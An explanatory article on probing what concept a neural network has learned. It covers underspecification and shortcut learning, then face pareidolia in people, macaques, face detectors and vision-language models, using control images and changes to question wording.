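# Testing what concept a neural network has learned with pareidolia, minimal images and caricature

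## Learned concepts and intended concepts

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "stop sign" or "malignant". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn their sorting rule from labelled pictures. A training procedure adjusts the network until its answers match the labels. The resulting rule is spread over millions of numbers, few of which mean anything alone, so even the people who trained the network do not know directly what rule it learned. One way to find out, taken from the study of human and animal perception, is to show the network carefully chosen pictures and record its answers.

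### How the networks work

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and puts the sum through a fixed function. The first layer receives the pixel values. The numbers that the units in between produce for a given picture are the network's internal activity. The last layer produces one number per class, the class score, and the answer is the class with the highest score. Most classifiers also convert the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into something that looks like probabilities,

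$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and people call the largest $p_k$ the network's confidence. These values add up to one whatever the picture shows. A network whose only classes are the ten digits will divide its full confidence among ten digits even when the picture is of a sofa.

Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the scores are from the correct label, and a method called gradient descent repeatedly shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The labelled pictures come from a source such as a hospital archive or a crawl of the web, and the training distribution is the probability that this source yields any given picture and label. Developers normally set aside a random share of the pictures and report accuracy on that held-out share, which estimates only how well the network will do on more pictures from the same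 source. A feature is any property of an image on which an answer might depend, such as pointed ears, a patch of snow or a faint trace of the camera.

Vision-language models take text as well as images. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, describes them as a visual encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers, plus a language model and some mechanism that connects the two. An older design, which became famous with OpenAI's CLIP in 2021, only scores how well a picture and a text match. CLIP's makers used 400 million image-text pairs from the web, as *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) recounts, and trained the model to give high similarity to pairs that belonged together and low similarity to the rest. To turn such a model into a classifier, one writes a sentence $t_k$ for each class ("a photo of a cat") and picks the best match,

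$$f(x) = \arg\max_k \ \mathrm{sim}\big(\phi_I(x), \phi_T(t_k)\big),$$

where $\phi_I$ and $\phi_T$ are the encoders for images and text. Recent models have mostly converged on a different arrangement, according to *Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026): the encoder's output goes into an already trained language model, which then answers in words.

### Many rules fit the same labels

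The intended concept $c(x)$ is the rule that the people training the network want it to follow on every image $x$, including unusual ones. The learned concept $f(x)$ is the rule the trained network actually follows over all inputs it could be given. Training compares the two only on a finite list of images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and pushes towards $f(x_i) = c(x_i)$ on those images. The labels do not constrain $f$ on any other input.

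An enormous number of rules can fit the same labelled examples. There are $2^{100}$, or roughly $10^{30}$, possible pictures of ten by ten pixels in which each pixel is black or white. Labelling a million different pictures fixes the answer only for those pictures, so $2^{\,2^{100}-10^6}$ yes-or-no rules agree with every label.

Counting alone proves little about real networks, though. Most of those rules are gibberish that no training procedure would ever find, because the network's design and the training method favour some rules over others (the usual name for this is inductive bias). What causes trouble in practice is that several simple and sensible rules survive. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, define the set of survivors as

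$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} \mid \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \},$$

all the functions in the network's repertoire $\mathcal{F}$ whose expected loss on the training distribution $p$ is at most some small $\varepsilon$. Held-out images cannot separate the members, since by definition they all do well on images from that source. Nor would perfect training help. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, points out that even the best possible predictor has a determinate value only for inputs that the training distribution can produce.

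In practice, training runs on the same task can learn different rules. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. The networks did about equally well on held-out data but performed differently on specially designed tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

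### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known account of how learned concepts differ from intended ones. It defines a shortcut as a rule that works on held-out images from the training source but fails on images that differ systematically from them. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, while the moons are smaller and always at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules sort these pictures perfectly, using shape, the number of white pixels or location. A person would use shape. The network used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects moved. A convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have used location, so which rule a network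 learns depends on its design as well as on the data.

The same thing happens with real pictures. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach. They also cite a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and did badly on scans from new hospitals. This has long been called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it. *GridVQA-X* (2026) applies the name to vision-language models that answer a question about a picture from the wording of the question alone.

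D'Amour and colleagues distinguish shortcuts that fit the data better than the intended concept from shortcuts that fit equally well. A network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. Those doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, so the most accurate rule on that dataset has to use the ink, and the intended concept fits worse. In the stars and moons example, the shortcut and the intended concept fit equally well, so the data do not distinguish between them.

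Some shortcuts are nearly invisible. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, imagined a network that separates pets from wild animals by camera, since owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wildlife with better equipment. A later experiment makes this example more plausible. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, recompressed ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 22 combinations of JPEG settings. They assigned one combination to each class and varied the probability that an image got its own class's setting instead of a random one. As that probability rose, the networks they trained did worse on ordinary test images and better on test images with the same pairing of class and setting. The learned concept changed even though the objects in the pictures, their labels and the intended concept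 stayed the same.

General accuracy is a poor guide to which concept a model has learned, even for large recent models. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models of the matching type on composite pictures of city cars and country cars. The background and a second object (a traffic light, a cow) each either fit the car or clash with it. This gives eight combinations, and each model is scored by its accuracy on its worst one. Two models that scored 83.1% and 83.0% on ImageNet scored 86.4% and 31.2% on this measure. Guessing between two labels would give 50%, so the second model's errors on that group were systematic. The score does not show which cue caused them, or whether the model just favoured one label throughout. But the two models clearly follow different rules, and this difference was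 not visible in their ImageNet results.

### The HappyFaces example

Stuart Armstrong and others at the company Aligned AI built a dataset that isolates the problem, described in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* (2022). Each picture shows a face with a word written across it. In the labelled data, every smiling face carries the word HAPPY and every other face carries SAD. Classifying by the face and classifying by the word therefore fit the labels equally well, and adding more labelled pictures of this kind would not change that.

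| Expression | Word | Label in training | Face rule | Word rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smiling | HAPPY | happy | happy | happy |
| not smiling | SAD | sad | sad | sad |
| smiling | SAD | none | happy | sad |
| not smiling | HAPPY | none | sad | happy |

Which rule is correct depends on what the developers wanted. The word is the shortcut if they wanted an emotion detector, and the face is the shortcut if they wanted a program that reads text in images. Aligned AI guessed that a typical network would rely on the word because it is more prominent.

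The rules "happy only if both the face and the word are" and "happy if either is" also fit the table's labelled rows. A smiling face with SAD on it is "happy" under the face rule and the "either" rule, but "sad" under the word rule and the "both" rule, so labelling that picture would still leave two possible rules. Singling out one rule requires labels for both of the conflicting pictures. Lee and colleagues write that one image of a cow in the desert would resolve whether a classifier should go by animal or by background, which is true as long as those are the only two candidates.

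Aligned AI wanted an algorithm that would find both rules by itself, using unlabelled pictures in which face and word sometimes conflict, and then ask a person once which rule was meant. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) later made the general point that identifying the intended concept is "fundamentally underspecified" when several human concepts coincide completely on the labelled data. Their method trains several classifiers to agree on the labelled images and to disagree confidently on some of the unlabelled ones. They concede that the classifiers may end up disagreeing over features that nobody cares about.

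### The logic of a perceptual test

In those projects a person labels the conflicting picture, and the label identifies $c$. A perceptual test puts the same kind of picture to the trained network, and the answer is evidence about $f$. The procedure is to list the rival concepts that fit what is already known, find inputs on which they disagree, observe the network's answer, and shift belief towards the rivals that predicted it. In symbols, for a rival $h$, a test image $x$ and an answer $a$,

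$$P(h \mid a, x) \propto P(a \mid h, x)\, P(h).$$

Suppose a network is equally likely to have learned the face rule or the word rule, and that it departs from its rule 10% of the time. It then labels a smiling face with the word SAD on it "sad". That answer has a probability of 0.9 under the word rule and 0.1 under the face rule, so the probability that the network learned the word rule rises from 50% to 90%. If the word had been HAPPY, both rules would have predicted "happy" with the same probability, and the answer would have left the two rules equally likely. For the same reason, high accuracy on ordinary photographs is weak evidence about which rule the network uses.

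Golan and colleagues automated the search for such inputs. For two models that classify handwritten digits, let $q_1$ be the first model's probability that an image contains a 7, and $q_2$ the second model's probability that it contains a 3. The simpler version of their score is the smaller of $q_1$ and $q_2$, which is high only if the first model confidently classifies the image as a 7 and the second confidently classifies it as a 3. Starting from noise, they changed the pixels step by step to raise the score until the two models plainly disagreed. They then asked people what they saw. Whatever people answered, at least one model had to be wrong about what they see. For pairs of ordinary classifiers, the images often looked like nothing recognizable, which counted against both models. A perceptual test can also count against every candidate rule, because an answer can rule out a candidate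 without showing that the list of candidates was complete.

### Acceptance, cause and likeness to people

Say that a network labels some picture "guitar". Three different questions arise, and people often run them together.

The first question is which inputs the network accepts as guitars. Geirhos and colleagues report that this set is vast and includes abstract patterns and images that look like noise, as well as guitars. Even a long list of accepted images does not by itself reveal what they have in common for the network. That requires finding out which features cause the answer, by changing one feature while holding the others fixed. D'Amour and colleagues describe tests of this kind that use matched sets, each made up of a base image and altered versions of it.

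Whether people use the same features is a separate question, and answering it requires data from people. Freiesleben gives the example of a network that distinguishes sweaters from shoes. It might use overall shape, which defines the classes, or pleats and laces, which people also notice. It might instead use a fine texture typical of sweaters, which is a reliable sign that people ignore, or a quirk of the dataset such as the background. A network that relied on texture could classify nearly every sweater in the world correctly and still work quite differently from a person. Golan and colleagues similarly note that the more accurate of two models may be the less human-like one. Being unlike people is not always a fault, since developers may want a medical network to do better than people do, as Geirhos and colleagues note.

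Typical photographs do little to show which concept a network has learned, because they contain all the cues at once. A portrait has two eyes above a mouth, skin, hair, a neck and a collar, so it fits every plausible rule for "face". If a network labels an electrical socket "face", it did not need skin or hair, at least for that picture. Cutting a photograph down until recognition fails shows how little of it was enough. Exaggerating what sets a face apart from the average, as a caricaturist does, shows whether the score keeps rising as the features go beyond anything in the training data, and so which direction of change increases it. A picture with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant separates shape from texture, which normally occur together, and shows which has more influence on the label.

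Pictures like these lie outside the training distribution, and sometimes the intended concept is not defined for them either. Geirhos and colleagues object to white noise as a test of generalisation because it has no intended answer. If $c(x)$ has no value for an image, the network's response is still part of $f$, but nobody can call it a mistake without first deciding what the right answer is.

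## Pareidolia in people and in networks

Pareidolia is the perception of a meaningful pattern, such as a face, in something that does not contain one. The word combines the Greek *para* ("beside" or "instead") with *eidōlon* ("image") (*Image type reveals evolutionarily shaped perceptual and conceptual mechanisms of pareidolia*, 2026). People see animals in rock formations and figures in tree bark, but most research is about faces in ordinary objects, such as an electrical outlet that looks startled.

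Pareidolia differs from hallucination in that it needs an outside object. According to *Pareidolia in a Built Environment as a Complex Phenomenological Ambiguous Stimuli*, people who experience pareidolia also know that what they see is not real. This separates it from an ordinary mistake. Someone who mistakes a coat on a hook for an intruder stops seeing the intruder once the light is on, but someone who sees a face in an outlet knows all along that it is an outlet and still sees the face. Seeing a smiley as a face is not pareidolia either, because someone drew it to depict a face and the viewer who says "face" is right. This last distinction is blurry in practice, since people also design objects to look like faces.

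A classifier that returns one label cannot express this double judgement. It may label an outlet "face" by mistake, or label it "outlet" while giving it a much higher face score than a plainer outlet would get. Researchers therefore say that a network shows pareidolia when it responds to illusory faces somewhat as it responds to real ones, and the details depend on which response they measure. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for regular patterns that appear in some networks' internal activity when the input is pure noise, by analogy with people who report faces and letters in noise.

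### How the human brain responds

People might see illusory faces quickly, from simple visual features, or slowly, by reinterpreting an object they have already recognised. In *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020) tested which is true using 96 photographs: 32 human faces, 32 objects with an illusory face, and 32 matched objects of the same kinds that looked as similar as possible but had no face. Twenty online raters scored how easily they could see a face in each photograph from 0 to 10, and the average scores were 9.96 for human faces, 6.27 for illusory faces and 0.70 for matched objects.

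Twenty-two people then saw each picture for 200 milliseconds during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields of brain activity. They judged whether the picture was tilted left or right, so they had no reason to search for faces. A program trained on the recordings could tell illusory faces from matched objects, and did so best about 160 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Real faces produced a peak at the same time and another at about 260 milliseconds, which was missing for illusory faces. In separate brain scans, activity in two face-selective areas distinguished illusory faces from matched objects, while activity in an object-selective area and a scene-selective area did not. Wardle and colleagues concluded that the brain has a fast face detector, tuned so broadly that it misses few faces but produces some false alarms, and that later processing soon corrects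 these errors.

Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, reanalysed these recordings using representational similarity analysis. For every pair of pictures, they correlated the two patterns of brain activity and subtracted the result from 1, which gave a 96-by-96 table of how differently the brain responded to each pair. They then compared this table with two idealised ones. The first grouped illusory faces with real faces, separate from objects, and the second grouped illusory faces with objects, separate from real faces. The correlation with the first table peaked at 165 milliseconds (r = 0.08), and with the second at 255 milliseconds (r = 0.20).

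From 130 milliseconds on, the second table always fitted better. Illusory faces started out closer to real faces than the matched objects were, but they were never closer to real faces than to objects. People sometimes summarise this as the brain seeing a face first and an object later, which overstates the result. Wardle and colleagues also point out that people keep seeing the face long after the face-like signal has faded. The early signal therefore differs from the experience of seeing a face, and a network's activity can resemble that signal without resembling the experience.

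*The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* (Cerrahoğlu, Jacques and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 44 epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. The patients saw six pictures a second. In some sequences every sixth picture was a human face, and in others every sixth was a face-like object, so a response specific to faces or to face-like objects would repeat once a second. Of the recording sites that responded selectively to face-like objects, 89% also responded selectively to human faces. The response to face-like objects was much weaker, but it began equally early and followed a similar time course, whereas Wardle and colleagues had found it to be briefer. Both teams take the early onset as evidence against slow reinterpretation.

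Turning the picture upside down severely impedes face pareidolia, according to *Dynamic brain communication underwriting face pareidolia* (2024), although the inverted picture contains the same parts.

### Macaques

Macaques look longer at objects with illusory faces than at similar objects without them. Jessica Taubert and colleagues showed this by presenting five rhesus macaques with every possible pairing of 45 photographs, 15 of which showed illusory faces, according to the magazine *Discover*. *A behavioral advantage for the face pareidolia illusion in peripheral vision* (2024) recounts that the preference disappears when surgeons remove the amygdala, a structure involved in directing attention to faces, from both sides of the brain.

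Monkeys may look at illusory faces without seeing them as faces, because they also like to look at small round things, which illusory faces tend to contain. Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* and report an experiment that makes it hard to dismiss. They recorded from the visual cortex of eight macaques, at sites including many that respond more to faces than to other objects. These face-selective sites also responded more to illusory faces than to matched objects, as one would expect if they were detecting the illusion.

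Sharma and colleagues then cut the pictures into quarters and shuffled them. People's average ratings of how face-like the pictures were fell from 7.23 to 1.84 out of 10. Raters who said they had never mentally reassembled the pictures gave the shuffled versions only 0.91, about the same as objects with no face. The face-selective sites in the monkeys kept a good part of their preference after the shuffling. The quarters containing the "eyes", shown one at a time, produced 75% to 78% of the original preference in the monkeys' cells, but only about 15% in people's ratings. How face-like people found a picture explained at most about 2% of the variation in how strongly a typical face-selective site responded to it.

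The monkeys' cells and the human raters both distinguished illusory faces from matched objects, but for largely different reasons. The cells responded to parts, such as a dark hole or an egg yolk, while people needed the parts to be arranged like a face. Sharma and colleagues leave open whether this is a difference between species or between single cells and perception. Cerrahoğlu and colleagues regard the evidence for pareidolia in other animals as mixed, and think the more recent work suggests the illusion is specific to humans.

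### Face detectors and the Faces in Things dataset

Until recently, nobody had enough pictures of pareidolia to test networks systematically. Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Faces in Things*, searched a huge public collection of web images with phrases such as "accidental faces" and kept about five thousand in which a person could see a face. For this dataset, called Faces in Things, a single annotator drew a box around each face and recorded how hard it was to spot, what emotion it showed and what it most resembled. The annotator judged only 47% of the faces to be accidental rather than designed, so many of the images are borderline cases between pareidolia and drawings.

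Hamilton and colleagues tested two versions of RetinaFace, a leading face detector, built on different underlying networks (MobileNet and ResNet50). A detector draws boxes on a picture and gives each box a confidence score. Lowering the confidence cut-off finds more of the faces but also lets in more false boxes. Average precision is the share of boxes that are correct, averaged over the range from finding few faces to finding all of them, so a detector does not get a low score merely for being cautious. They also fine-tuned the detectors, continuing their training for a while on other pictures.

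| Extra training | MobileNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| more human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| animal and illusory faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

Detectors trained only on human faces mostly missed illusory ones. Blurring, noise and other distortions of the training pictures helped slightly or not at all. Training on animal faces helped much more. Hamilton and colleagues say it closed around half of the gap to a detector trained on illusory faces, which is true of the ResNet50 version, but for the MobileNet version the rise from 9.8% to 16.7% closes less than a third of the gap. The researchers suggest that people may see faces in things partly because their ancestors needed to spot animals as well as one another. The experiment shows that a detector with a broader target produces more pareidolia, but it cannot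 show that human evolution took this route.

The comparison also favors people. Every picture is in the dataset because a person saw a face in it, so people are bound to score almost perfectly. The dataset leaves out pictures in which a detector finds a face and people do not. A dataset built from the detector's false alarms could make people seem to lack pareidolia instead.

### Why some textures produce more faces than others

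Hamilton and colleagues also asked why people do not see faces in every rough wall and proposed two mathematical models. Both predict that illusory faces are most common in images of intermediate complexity.

The first is a Gaussian model. It builds a random image $\mathbf{y}$ by adding up fixed patterns $\mathbf{y}_i$, called modes, which one can picture as light and dark waves ranging from very broad to very fine:

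$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_i n_i \mathbf{y}_i .$$

The amount $n_i$ of each wave is random. It comes from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, so a process with large $\sigma_i$ for the fine waves makes busy images. The face that the observer is looking for is a template, described in the same terms by a list of amounts $a_i$. The observer tolerates some deviation in each wave, and $\gamma_i$ says how much. To find how well wave $i$ will match on average, one multiplies the tolerance curve by the probability of each possible $n_i$ and adds up over all of them:

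$$P(a_i) = \int \frac{e^{-(n_i-a_i)^2/2\gamma_i^2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\gamma_i}\cdot\frac{e^{-n_i^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma_i}\,dn_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(\sigma_i^2+\gamma_i^2)}}\;e^{-a_i^2/2(\sigma_i^2+\gamma_i^2)} .$$

The waves vary independently and all of them have to match, so the value for the whole face is the product $P(a) = \prod_i P(a_i)$. (These are densities, so only comparisons between them mean anything.)

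The peak follows from the formula for a single wave. Suppose the face template contains a lot of some broad wave, $a_i = 3$, and the tolerance is $\gamma_i = 1$. With no randomness in that wave, the value is 0.004, because the image never contains enough of it. With $\sigma_i^2 = 8$ the value rises to 0.081. With $\sigma_i^2 = 99$ it falls back to 0.038, because the amount now varies so widely that it is seldom near 3. In general, the best variance is $a_i^2 - \gamma_i^2$, or zero if that is negative. For a fine wave that the template contains only a little of, $a_i = 0.5$, the value is 0.35 with no randomness and 0.13 with $\sigma_i^2 = 8$, so random fine detail lowers the value. Hamilton and colleagues assume a template with strong broad waves and progressively weaker fine ones, so the best images for pareidolia have plenty of coarse structure and little fine structure.

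Their second model replaces waves with features. A face needs an eye at the top left, an eye at the top right, a nose in the centre and a mouth below. Features of each of these four types turn up at random, on average $\lambda$ of them per region. Each region must contain exactly one feature of the right type, which has probability $\lambda e^{-\lambda}$, and none of the three wrong types, which has probability $e^{-3\lambda}$. Over four regions this gives

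$$P = \left(\lambda e^{-\lambda}\cdot e^{-3\lambda}\right)^4 = \lambda^4 e^{-16\lambda},$$

which is largest at $\lambda = 1/4$. At that rate a region contains one feature of any type on average, and a face appears about seven times in 100,000. A blank wall has too few features to make a face, and gravel has too many in the wrong places.

To test the prediction, Hamilton and colleagues showed 14 people noise images at nine levels of fineness and asked how many faces they saw in each, from zero to nine. The counts peaked at an intermediate level, as did the fine-tuned networks' detections. This agreement is weak evidence that people and the networks share a concept. The models that predict the peak include nothing about faces beyond a template with several parts, so they predict a peak for almost any observer that matches images against such a template. Hamilton and colleagues found the same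 kind of peak in the Viola-Jones detector, a much older program that adds up simple contrasts between light and dark rectangles.

### Networks trained on different tasks

Gupta and Dobs wanted to know what kind of training produces pareidolia. They trained five networks of the same design, a standard convolutional network called VGG16, on different tasks using photographs of 1,714 people and 423 kinds of object. The first network learned to identify both the people and the kinds of object, the second only the objects, and the third only the people. The fourth learned the kinds of object plus a single class "face", and the fifth learned the individual people plus a single class "object". None of the networks was trained on a set of illusory faces.

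They then showed the networks the 96 pictures from Wardle and colleagues and built the same kind of 96-by-96 table from each network's second-to-last layer. They correlated each table with the brain's table at each moment.

| Training | Peak correlation with brain | "Eyes" support face / object | "Mouth" supports face / object |
|---|---|---|---|
| people and objects | 0.13 | 0.72 / much lower | 0.67 / much lower |
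| objects only | 0.14 | 0.42 / 0.56 | 0.64 / 0.37 |
| objects, plus "face" | 0.13 | 0.52 / 0.50 | 0.65 / 0.30 |
| people only | 0.08 | 0.46 / 0.52 | 0.49 / 0.50 |
| people, plus "object" | 0.07 | 0.48 / 0.53 | 0.63 / 0.35 |

The networks trained to distinguish kinds of objects matched the brain better. Training them to recognise individual people as well did not improve the match further, although Gupta and Dobs had expected it to.

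All these correlations are small. A correlation of 0.14 corresponds to about 2% of the variation in the brain's table. They are small partly because recordings of single people at single moments are noisy, so even a perfect model would fall well short of 1. Studies that average more data find much larger correlations. Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, found a correlation of 0.73 between face-selective units in networks and a face-selective area of the brain after averaging over 40 types of picture and 32 people. The correlations in the table also cover all 96 pictures, including how real faces differ from one another and from objects. Gupta and Dobs therefore estimated how much of the shared variation came specifically from a resemblance between illusory and real faces. It was at most 0.0021, or about 0.2%,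 in the network trained on both people and objects and 0.0018 in the network trained only on objects, which is weak evidence for ranking the networks.

Comparing the networks layer by layer gives a clearer result. In networks that had learned to recognise kinds of object, illusory faces kept or increased their resemblance to real faces through most of the layers. In networks that had learned to recognise individual people but not kinds of object, the resemblance was weak and faded after the early layers, and real faces ended up represented very differently from everything else. The features that faces share with outlets are apparently of little use for telling one person from another. However, some of the resemblance came from simple properties such as brightness, since it shrank when Gupta and Dobs equalised these across the pictures.

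Gupta and Dobs last tested which parts of an illusory face affected each network's answer. They gave each network a new two-way output, "face" or "object", and trained it on 1,000 pictures of each without changing the convolutional layers. Then they covered one patch of an illusory face at a time and measured how the score changed. If covering the "eyes" lowered the face score, the eyes had supported the answer "face". The last two columns of the table give the share of the eye or mouth area that supported each answer. The eyes clearly supported "face" over "object" only in the network trained on both people and objects. Since earlier work had found that people rely most on the eyes of illusory faces, they concluded that human-like pareidolia requires both kinds of training.

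The data support a narrower claim, about eyes rather than face-like features in general, because three of the other networks used the mouth almost as much as the network trained on both tasks did. The contrast is also based on only 32 pictures and one network per kind of training. The random seed alone can change which rule a network learns, so separating the effect of the task from chance would take several networks of each kind. Covering the eyes also does not show whether the network needs them to be *above the mouth*. The macaque cells in the experiment by Sharma and colleagues depended on the "eyes" too, but they kept responding when the face was in pieces.

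### What a shared error shows

Shared errors are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because people often reach the right answer independently but rarely make the same odd mistake independently. If two pupils both write that the capital of Australia is Wagga Wagga, their teacher will suspect copying. Errors can similarly help show which rule a network uses to detect faces. Most rules would classify a portrait as a face, but only some would classify an electrical outlet that looks like a face as one. A rule based on two dark spots above a bar would do so, while a rule based on skin colour and hair would not. If a network responds to that outlet but not to a similar one without the illusion, that is evidence against the skin-and-hair rule.

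The evidence does not show a shared concept, because different rules can produce the same error. The outlet fits both "two dark spots above a bar" and "a dark round spot anywhere". The macaque recordings are a real example. Sharma and colleagues fitted a model only to a site's responses to ordinary objects, using features from a network trained to categorise objects. Although the fitting did not involve the idea of a face, the model could predict how strongly the site would prefer illusory faces.

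The absence of pareidolia is even harder to interpret, since a good face detector may be right not to show it. If its developers want it to find human faces, the correct answer for an electrical outlet that looks like a face is "no face". Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) report in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* that RetinaFace returned a face for only about 1% of the marked regions in the Faces in Things dataset, which is a success by that standard. People who see a face in an outlet would also say no if asked whether a person was there, because they do not count it as a human face.

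How readily a detector should accept doubtful faces also depends on the cost of its mistakes. Suppose that $p$ is the probability that something is a real face, that a miss costs $C_M$ and that a false alarm costs $C_F$. Saying "face" is then the cheaper choice whenever

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

For an animal that might overlook a predator, a miss could be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so it should react to anything with more than a 1% chance of being a face. A program that counts museum visitors has no such reason to count a fire extinguisher that looks slightly like a face. The two could compute the same probability $p$ of a face for every image and still show very different amounts of pareidolia, because a yes-or-no answer depends on both the features an observer uses and its willingness to say yes.

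Comparing the scores for an illusory face and its matched object is therefore more informative, even when both are too low for the network to answer "face", as is testing which changes to the picture remove the difference. For people, shuffling the parts or turning the picture upside down removes most of it. If the same changes removed it for a network, then a response to dark round spots anywhere in the picture would no longer be a good explanation. Chen and colleagues ran a test of this kind on recent vision models, with scrambled and blank versions of the regions as controls.

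## Whether an answer depends on the face

Suppose a vision-language model receives a cropped photograph of an electrical outlet, must classify it as a human, an animal, a cartoon, an alien or something else, and answers "human". The answer alone does not show what led to it. The model may have responded to the holes and the slot as if they were eyes and a mouth. Dark spots in any arrangement might have been enough, as they largely were for the macaque cells, or the model might give the same answer for a piece of bare wall next to the outlet. The words "a human face" in the question might have pushed it towards that answer, or "human" might be its default when the image provides little evidence.

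### Control images and selectivity

A control image matches the test image except that it lacks the property under study. Chen and colleagues made three controls for each of 400 illusory faces from the Faces in Things dataset. They chose faces that the dataset's annotator had not thought human-like, so "human" was never the annotator's answer.

| Control | How they made it | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
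| background | a square cut from elsewhere in the same photograph | scene, lighting, camera |
| shuffled | the region cut into 8 by 8 tiles, in random order | colours and small details |
| blank | a patch of the region's average colour | overall colour |

The selectivity of the answer "human" is the rate on the face-like regions minus the rate on a control,

$$\Delta_c = p_r - p_c,$$

where $p_r$ is the share of regions that the model labels "human" and $p_c$ is the share of controls of type $c$, with the same question both times. If $\Delta_c$ is near zero, whatever produces the answer is probably present in the control as well.

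Chen and colleagues tested six models. LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM answer in words, and two sizes of CLIP pick the description that best matches the picture. The sixth, ViT, is an image classifier with no language component. They averaged its outputs over the annotated pictures in each category and assigned each new picture to the category with the nearest average. The table shows the percentage of "human" answers when each category came with a short definition, such as "a human face".

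| Model | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0 | 12.2 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 100.0 |
| SmolVLM | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| CLIP, smaller | 18.8 | 28.2 | 86.0 | 31.0 |
| CLIP, larger | 43.8 | 50.5 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| ViT | 5.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL would look much alike from the first column alone. For LLaVA-1.5, selectivity is 47 points against the background, 34 against the shuffled tiles and 59 against the blank patch. So something in the region causes most of its "human" answers, and the arrangement of the parts seems to matter a lot. The model still labelled a quarter of the shuffled regions "human", possibly because a small "eye" can fit inside one tile and survive the shuffling.

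For Qwen2-VL, the same three differences are about 0, −8 and −49 points. It labelled every blank patch "human", so the content of a picture mostly made that answer less likely. When Chen and colleagues asked it to describe 20 of the blank patches, it described a person every time, typically "a person standing in a room with a white wall and a window". With no image at all, it gave the same description and also answered "human" to the question with definitions, even when they moved "human" to the end of the list. A rerun at higher numerical precision gave the same labels, so a rounding fault is unlikely. Both models labelled all 400 photographs of real faces "human", so a test on real faces would not have distinguished them either.

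It would be wrong to say that Qwen2-VL ignores the faces, though. Across the whole dataset, it answered "human" for 75% of the illusory faces that the annotator had thought human-like and for 51% of the others. A model that gave its default answer regardless of the picture would show no such gap. Selectivity is an average over images, and an average of zero can hide faces that raise the rate along with others that lower it. (The human-like group may also differ from the rest in ways that have nothing to do with faces.)

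SmolVLM shows another weakness of the measure. It labelled 19 of the 400 regions "human", against one background and one shuffled region, so nearly all of its few "human" answers depended on the intact region. Yet its selectivity against the background is under 5 points, because it gave that answer for so few regions. It also recognised 93% of the real faces. A difference between two rates mixes how often a model gives an answer with how strictly the answer depends on the face, so it helps to read the two rates as well.

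Chen and colleagues ran two detectors on the same dataset for comparison. RetinaFace responded to about 1% of the regions. It responded more often to human-like faces (2.5%) than to others (0.7%), and more often to faces that the annotator found easy to spot than to hard ones. YOLOv8, a general object detector, found a "person" in 8.6% of the regions, but on the 400 controlled images it did so about as often in the background crops as in the illusory faces. YOLOv8's higher rate is therefore weaker evidence of pareidolia than RetinaFace's very low one.

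### The wording of the question

When only the question changes and the image stays the same, any change in the answer must come from the wording. Besides the wording with definitions, Chen and colleagues used one that only named the categories and one that widened the first category to "a human face or human-like face pattern".

LLaVA-1.5 labelled 11% of the 400 regions "human" with bare names, 59% with definitions and 96% with the wider categories. "Human" is arguably correct with the wider categories, since a face in an outlet is a human-like face pattern. But LLaVA-1.5 also gave that answer for nearly every background crop and for all the shuffled and blank images, so its selectivity was slightly negative. With bare names, selectivity was within 6 points of zero against all three controls. Only the wording with definitions therefore gives evidence that LLaVA-1.5 responds to the arrangement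 of a face. The other two do not rule this out, because a model that answers "human" almost always or almost never has little room to answer differently for faces and controls.

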